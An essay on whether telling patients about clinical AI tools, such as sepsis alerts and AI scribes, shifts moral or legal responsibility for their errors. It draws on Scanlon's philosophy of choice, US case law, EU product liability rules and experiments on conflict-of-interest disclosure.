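UC San Diego's notice names the doctor who reviewed an AI-drafted message, so the patient knows whom to hold responsible if the advice is wrong. Other notices may make responsibility less clear, because a hospital that has told patients about its software, or had them tick a box accepting it, may feel that the patients now share responsibility for the software's mistakes.

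### What consent permits

A patient who consents to an operation can't complain merely because a risk her surgeon explained came true despite competent surgery. But she hasn't agreed to let him operate drunk or leave a swab inside her, and listing more risks on the consent form wouldn't change that.

A patient who agrees to an AI scribe permits her doctor to record the consultation. If the program writes down ten times the right dose and the doctor signs the note without reading it, her consent to the recording doesn't excuse him.

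Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London argue in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that consent suits choices that depend on a patient's own preferences, such as whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before booking a therapy appointment. It doesn't suit arrangements that everyone in a hospital relies on, such as sterile technique, because a patient's signature can't make dirty instruments acceptable. They treat sepsis alerts more like sterile technique, since neither patients nor clinicians can usually opt out of them. They think a hospital must first show that either kind of tool is safe, effective and fair.

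A choice can move some responsibility to the person who makes it. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon tries to explain why. He rejects the view that consent binds people because it expresses their will, which would mean that a clause they never noticed can't bind them. He gives the example of a gym that is closing down and tells members it will give anything left in the lockers to charity after 1 April. A member means to fetch his tennis racquet but forgets. He never decided to give it up, but the owners may give it away because they gave him a fair chance to collect it. Scanlon also imagines clicking "Agree" on a software update and then wondering whether he has just promised Bill Gates half his income. That clause wouldn't bind him, because nobody should have to expect such a thing in the terms of a software update, and the stakes are far too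 high for a careless click.

### A town moves its waste

Fairness requires more when the choice involves danger. Scanlon's *The Significance of Choice* (1988) describes a town that must dig up hazardous waste before it seeps into the water supply. The officials fence off the site, wet the waste down, cover the trucks, and move it when few people are about. They also put up signs and warn everyone to stay indoors. Some chemicals escape anyway and injure a few people with sensitive lungs. One man missed every announcement and went for his usual walk. A woman heard the warnings, became curious and climbed the fence.

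Scanlon rejects what he calls the Forfeiture View, which says that the woman gave up her right to complain by knowingly taking the risk. One of his reasons is the case of another resident, who heard the warning, forgot about it and was exercising in his yard when the trucks went by. He never decided to take a risk, but if the officials did enough to warn and protect him, he has no more right to complain than the woman does. Whether he can complain depends on what the officials did for him, and the warning is only part of that.

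A voluntary choice doesn't excuse officials who took too few precautions. If they had put up signs but left the trucks uncovered, they couldn't defend themselves by pointing out that residents had chosen to go outside.

The man who missed the announcements is a harder case. Scanlon thinks the officials did enough for him too, because reaching every resident would have been too burdensome. But he was worse off than the woman in one respect, because what happened to him never depended on his choice.

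In *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* (2007), Voorhoeve objects to how Scanlon values the woman's choice. Scanlon says the warning put her in a good position because people in general benefit from being warned. Voorhoeve replies that officials can often predict that an ordinary warning won't protect some of the people who get it. Governments rely on such predictions when they replace the text on cigarette packets with pictures. In his view, the value of an opportunity depends on the results a person could achieve with it and on how well placed she is, given her dispositions, to achieve the good ones.

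Voorhoeve's point matters for AI notices because hospitals can test those notices. If a hospital finds that few patients understand its notice, or that patients can't act on it, the hospital shouldn't count the notice as much of a protection.

### What is "enough" for a sepsis alert?

In Mello's hypothetical case, a patient, Mr Park, died after his hospital's software, VitalSign, failed to send an alert. Nurses used to screen every patient at the start of each shift, using observation and a simpler, less accurate calculator. Mello asks whether the hospital should have told nurses to use the software only as a supplement to the old screening.

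Suppose that out of 100 patients with sepsis, the old screening caught 60 in time and the software catches 80. The software is better overall, but suppose it misses 5 of the 60 patients whom the nurses would have caught. Those 5 are worse off because the hospital switched, and Mr Park may be one of them. If the hospital had used both methods, it would have caught 85.

Whether replacing the old screening was acceptable depends on what the hospital would have had to give up to keep it. If the screening took a few minutes per patient, the hospital didn't do enough. If it would have taken nurses away from sicker patients, the hospital could have kept it only for patients for whom the software was likely to be wrong, such as those with unusual vital signs after surgery.

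Other precautions correspond to the fences and covered trucks. Hatherley lists "silent" testing, in which a hospital tries out a system before staff use it in patient care, followed by monitoring for errors and declining performance. The hospital can also tell nurses which patients the software is less accurate for.

A notice to Mr Park comes after all of these. The townspeople could protect themselves by staying indoors, but a patient who can't opt out of the software has no similar protection. His family might use the notice to report symptoms missing from his record, a real but much smaller benefit.

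### Three legal claims

After a death like Mr Park's, a lawyer would separate three claims that a single consent form might seem to answer.

| Claim | Usual defendant | What the claimant must show | Effect of having told the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to disclose | Doctor or hospital | They withheld a material fact, and knowing it would have changed the decision | Defeats the claim if the disclosure covered that fact |
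| Negligent use | Nurse, doctor or hospital | Their care fell below the required standard and caused the injury | Generally none |
| Defective product | Developer | The software was defective and the defect caused the injury | Little, unless the injured person misused it |

Maria Brady's case shows how easily jurors mix up the first two claims. Her podiatrist, William Urbas, operated four times on one of her toes between 2008 and 2010, and she signed a consent form before each operation. The toe ended up shorter and less stable. She sued him for negligence in the last three operations but didn't claim that he had failed to warn her. The trial judge let the jury see the forms anyway. During deliberations the jurors asked for the forms because they wanted to know what she had agreed to. They then found that Urbas had not been negligent.

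In *Brady v. Urbas* (2015), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a patient's consent is generally irrelevant to a negligence claim, because her agreement to an operation doesn't make it more or less likely that the surgeon was careless. Information about the risks can still be relevant, since it may help show what competent care involves. By the same reasoning, Mr Park's hospital might show a jury that all sepsis software misses some cases, but not that he signed a form accepting this.

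The judges did not decide whether a patient can accept the risks of an experimental or unconventional treatment, for which doctors have no settled standard of care. Other courts have suggested that a patient may be able to, and a hospital might argue that its AI is new enough to qualify. That argument would be weak for a sepsis alert, because patients don't choose it, but stronger if a patient had heard the particular risks of an unproven treatment that relied on AI and chosen it over a standard one.

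Hospitals have also tried to escape liability by contract. When Hugo Tunkl entered the UCLA Medical Center in 1956, he signed admission papers releasing the hospital from liability for its employees' negligence, as long as it had chosen them carefully. He was in great pain and under sedation, and probably couldn't read the form, but the jury decided that he knew or should have known what it meant. In *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court held that the release was invalid even so, because patients need hospital care, can't negotiate the terms, can't pay extra for protection against negligence, and place themselves under the hospital's control.

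The hospital also argued that it did research, and that the standard of care for new treatments might not yet be settled. The judges replied that patients would still have to prove negligence, and that the standard would take the experimental nature of the treatment into account. This is a good answer to hospitals that want special protection because AI is new. The Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with human participants, also forbids consent forms that release researchers from liability for negligence or appear to.

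Chatbot users may have less protection than hospital patients. *Assumption of Risk in Consumer Contracts and the Distraction of Unconscionability* explains that American courts now usually enforce liability waivers in consumer contracts unless the terms are extremely unfair. Someone who clicks through a health app's terms may therefore give up claims that a hospital couldn't make her waive.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is stricter. It covers products, including AI and other software, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Manufacturers can't use a contract to limit or exclude their liability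 to the injured person. According to the directive's preamble, a warning doesn't make a defective product safe. A court may still reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, for instance by ignoring clear instructions, but a patient like Mr Park never operates the software.

An American family would face more obstacles. Mello notes that courts may not treat AI as a product, and that a developer may argue that it owes patients no duty when a nurse makes the final decision. If nobody can explain why the model gave a low score, it is hard to prove that a defect caused it. Mello advises hospitals to protect themselves by negotiating with the developer over who will pay for losses. Such a contract may determine who pays the family, but it doesn't reduce what the hospital owes them.

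### Disclosure as a shield

Hatherley worries that clinicians, hospitals and developers could use disclosure as a "buffer" against accountability for systems they designed or used badly. A hospital might also see the notice as proof that it had done its duty, and feel free to use a system it should have fixed or withdrawn.

*Brady* and *Tunkl* limit how far consent can shift responsibility in court, but most disputes never get there. Mello points out that few negligent injuries lead to claims. A family that remembers signing a form about AI may assume that they accepted whatever the AI did, much as the jurors in *Brady* may have assumed the patient had accepted the harm.

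Disclosure may also change how the person making it behaves. The best-known evidence comes from experiments on conflicts of interest in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Cain's dissertation of the same title describes a game in which 147 Carnegie Mellon University students acted as estimators or advisers. Estimators saw jars of coins briefly from a distance and earned more for guessing their value accurately. Advisers examined the jars closely and suggested values to the estimators.

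| How the advisers earned money | Average suggestion |
|---|---|
| More for accurate estimates, as estimators knew | $16.48 |
| More for high estimates, without estimators knowing | $20.16 |
| More for high estimates, as estimators knew | $24.16 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict of interest suggested a value $3.32 higher than they privately believed a jar was worth. When the conflict was disclosed, they suggested over $7 more than their private estimate. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or because they feel entitled to be selfish once they have warned the other person.

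The estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for this. In another experiment, 112 students answered factual questions, such as the size of the US population, after seeing a suggested answer that was far too high or too low. Some also learned that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers in one direction. This warning made no significant difference to how much their answers followed the suggestion.

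Later work has partly confirmed these findings. In a replication of another of the team's experiments, in which advisers recommended house prices, disclosure again made the advice more biased. In the pooled data from the original and the replication, people who received the advice also did worse financially when the conflict of interest was disclosed. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), advisers whose reputations were at stake gave fairly honest advice until the researchers introduced disclosure, which led them to bias their advice in ways that were hard to detect.

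Professionals may behave differently from students playing a role. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure typically made the advice of professional financial and medical advisers less biased, because it reminded them to put their clients first. *Nothing to Declare* reports that disclosure can also help when advisers can avoid the conflict. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are less optimistic about medicine. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying, whereas doctors' bias is often unintentional.

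All of this research concerns money. A nurse who tells a family about a sepsis alert earns nothing if they trust it, so she has no financial reason to exaggerate. Staff or managers could still become less careful because they feel the family has been warned, but these experiments don't test that. The experiments apply more directly to Practice Fusion's opioid alert, or to a hospital that discloses that it chose a system to save money. A patient may also find it awkward to reject advice after such a disclosure. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2019) found that people worry that refusing will look like an accusation of bias, though they worry less when someone other than the adviser discloses the conflict. A hospital could therefore disclose payments from its suppliers itself instead of leaving this to each doctor.

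### The case against silence

Hatherley's worry is a good reason to stop hospitals from using disclosure as a defence, but a weaker reason for saying nothing, because patients who don't know about a risk still bear it. They are like the man who went for his walk after missing a warning, except that nobody tried to warn them.

The woman in the breast screening example can avoid her extra risk by going to another clinic, but only if she knows about the risk. If the clinic tells her and she still goes there because it is closer, she accepts the extra chance of a missed cancer. She doesn't accept the consequences of a faulty installation or of a radiologist who never looked at the scan. If the clinic could easily have sent scans like hers to human readers, offering her a choice isn't enough.

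Hatherley would say that a clinic shouldn't use such software on her at all, and often he would be right. But the clinic may need time to replace it, and if it doesn't tell her about the software in the meantime, she loses the one protection she could use herself.

Not telling patients about the software can also protect the hospital. Mr Park's family can't ask why the software missed him if they don't know it was monitoring him, and they may put his death down to bad luck. A notice that makes one patient less likely to blame the hospital may lead another patient's family to ask for the alert records.

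### Does a warning change whom people blame?

*Consent-GPT S1 UK Sample* (2024) is the preregistered plan for a British experiment on when people think a patient is justified in suing over a complication. The scenarios varied whether the patient had been told about the risk beforehand and whether the surgeon, a junior doctor or an AI system had obtained consent. The 376 participants were slightly more willing to support a lawsuit when AI had obtained consent, but whether the risk had been properly disclosed influenced them most. The law treats a failure to warn in roughly the same way. However, the experiment tested disclosure of a surgical risk, not disclosure of AI involvement.

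Jurors may also react to what they learn about the software after the event. Grayson Baird of Brown University and colleagues gave two groups of mock jurors, 652 and 682 people, a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, jurors judged radiologists more harshly when the AI had disagreed with them, but less so when the jurors also learned how often the AI was wrong. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a follow-up with 282 people, which found that the way a radiologist works with the AI also affects these judgments.

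Other evidence suggests that people mostly blame the clinician. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2026) summarises surveys in which the public mainly held doctors responsible for harm from AI-assisted care, while doctors more often pointed to developers and institutions. Junior doctors in a small survey, *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, put more of the responsibility on clinicians. Thirty-eight percent thought the clinician alone was responsible when care involving AI went wrong, and most of the others thought the clinician shared responsibility with the hospital, the developer or both. None blamed the developer alone. Since 89% also thought clinicians should tell patients about AI, these doctors evidently didn't see disclosure as a way to shift blame.

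A notice could still make people blame the patient. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) had mock jurors judge the victim, the AI's user and the company that deployed it. They considered whether each party caused the harm, intended it, should have prevented it, and could have done so with reasonable effort. The study included a prior warning among the reasons to think that someone should have prevented the harm. Jurors who apply that reasoning to a patient need to ask whether the patient could have acted on the warning.

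A direct test would give mock jurors Mr Park's case and vary only whether the hospital had told his family about VitalSign. If jurors awarded less when the family had been told, judges would have a reason to keep such notices out of negligence trials, as the court in *Brady* did with consent forms.

### Who is responsible for Mr Park?

| | If the family didn't know about the software | If the family did know |
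|---|---|---|
| Developer | Responsible if it knew, or should have discovered, that the software misread patients like him, and didn't tell the hospital | No change |
| Hospital | Responsible if it relied on the software without testing it on such patients, or kept its limits from nurses | No change |
| Nurse | Responsible if she noticed that he was getting worse and waited for an alert | Also responsible if she dismissed the family's concerns because there was no alert |
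| Mr Park and his family | Not responsible | Not responsible for the missed alert |

The developer's share of responsibility depends on what it told the hospital. If it said that the software struggled with patients whose vital signs were already unusual, the hospital should have kept the old screening for them. If it never analysed such patients, or did and withheld the results, the hospital had less chance to protect Mr Park. But if the hospital never asked, it can't put all the blame on the developer, since asking takes little effort.

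The family is most likely to blame the nurse, Ms Dee, and she is perhaps the easiest person to blame unfairly. If the hospital told her that VitalSign had replaced the check at the start of each shift, she was following instructions when she didn't make one. She bears more responsibility if the hospital had warned her that the software misread patients recovering from surgery, because she then had a reason and a way to watch the patient more closely. Telling Ms Dee about the weakness therefore shifts some responsibility to her, but telling the Parks shifts hardly any to them, because they have neither her training nor her authority.

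There may also be nobody to blame. If the hospital tested the software properly and kept the old screening, and Ms Dee watched Mr Park carefully, sepsis could still have developed too fast for anyone to catch it. His sepsis would then have been a risk of hospital care rather than the result of negligence, whether or not his family had heard of VitalSign.

A useful notice would give the family something they can do, such as calling a nurse if Mr Park becomes confused or unusually drowsy. If they noticed his confusion and told nobody, they might blame themselves, but the hospital would still have had the duty to monitor him. If they did call, Ms Dee could no longer say that nothing had drawn her attention to him.
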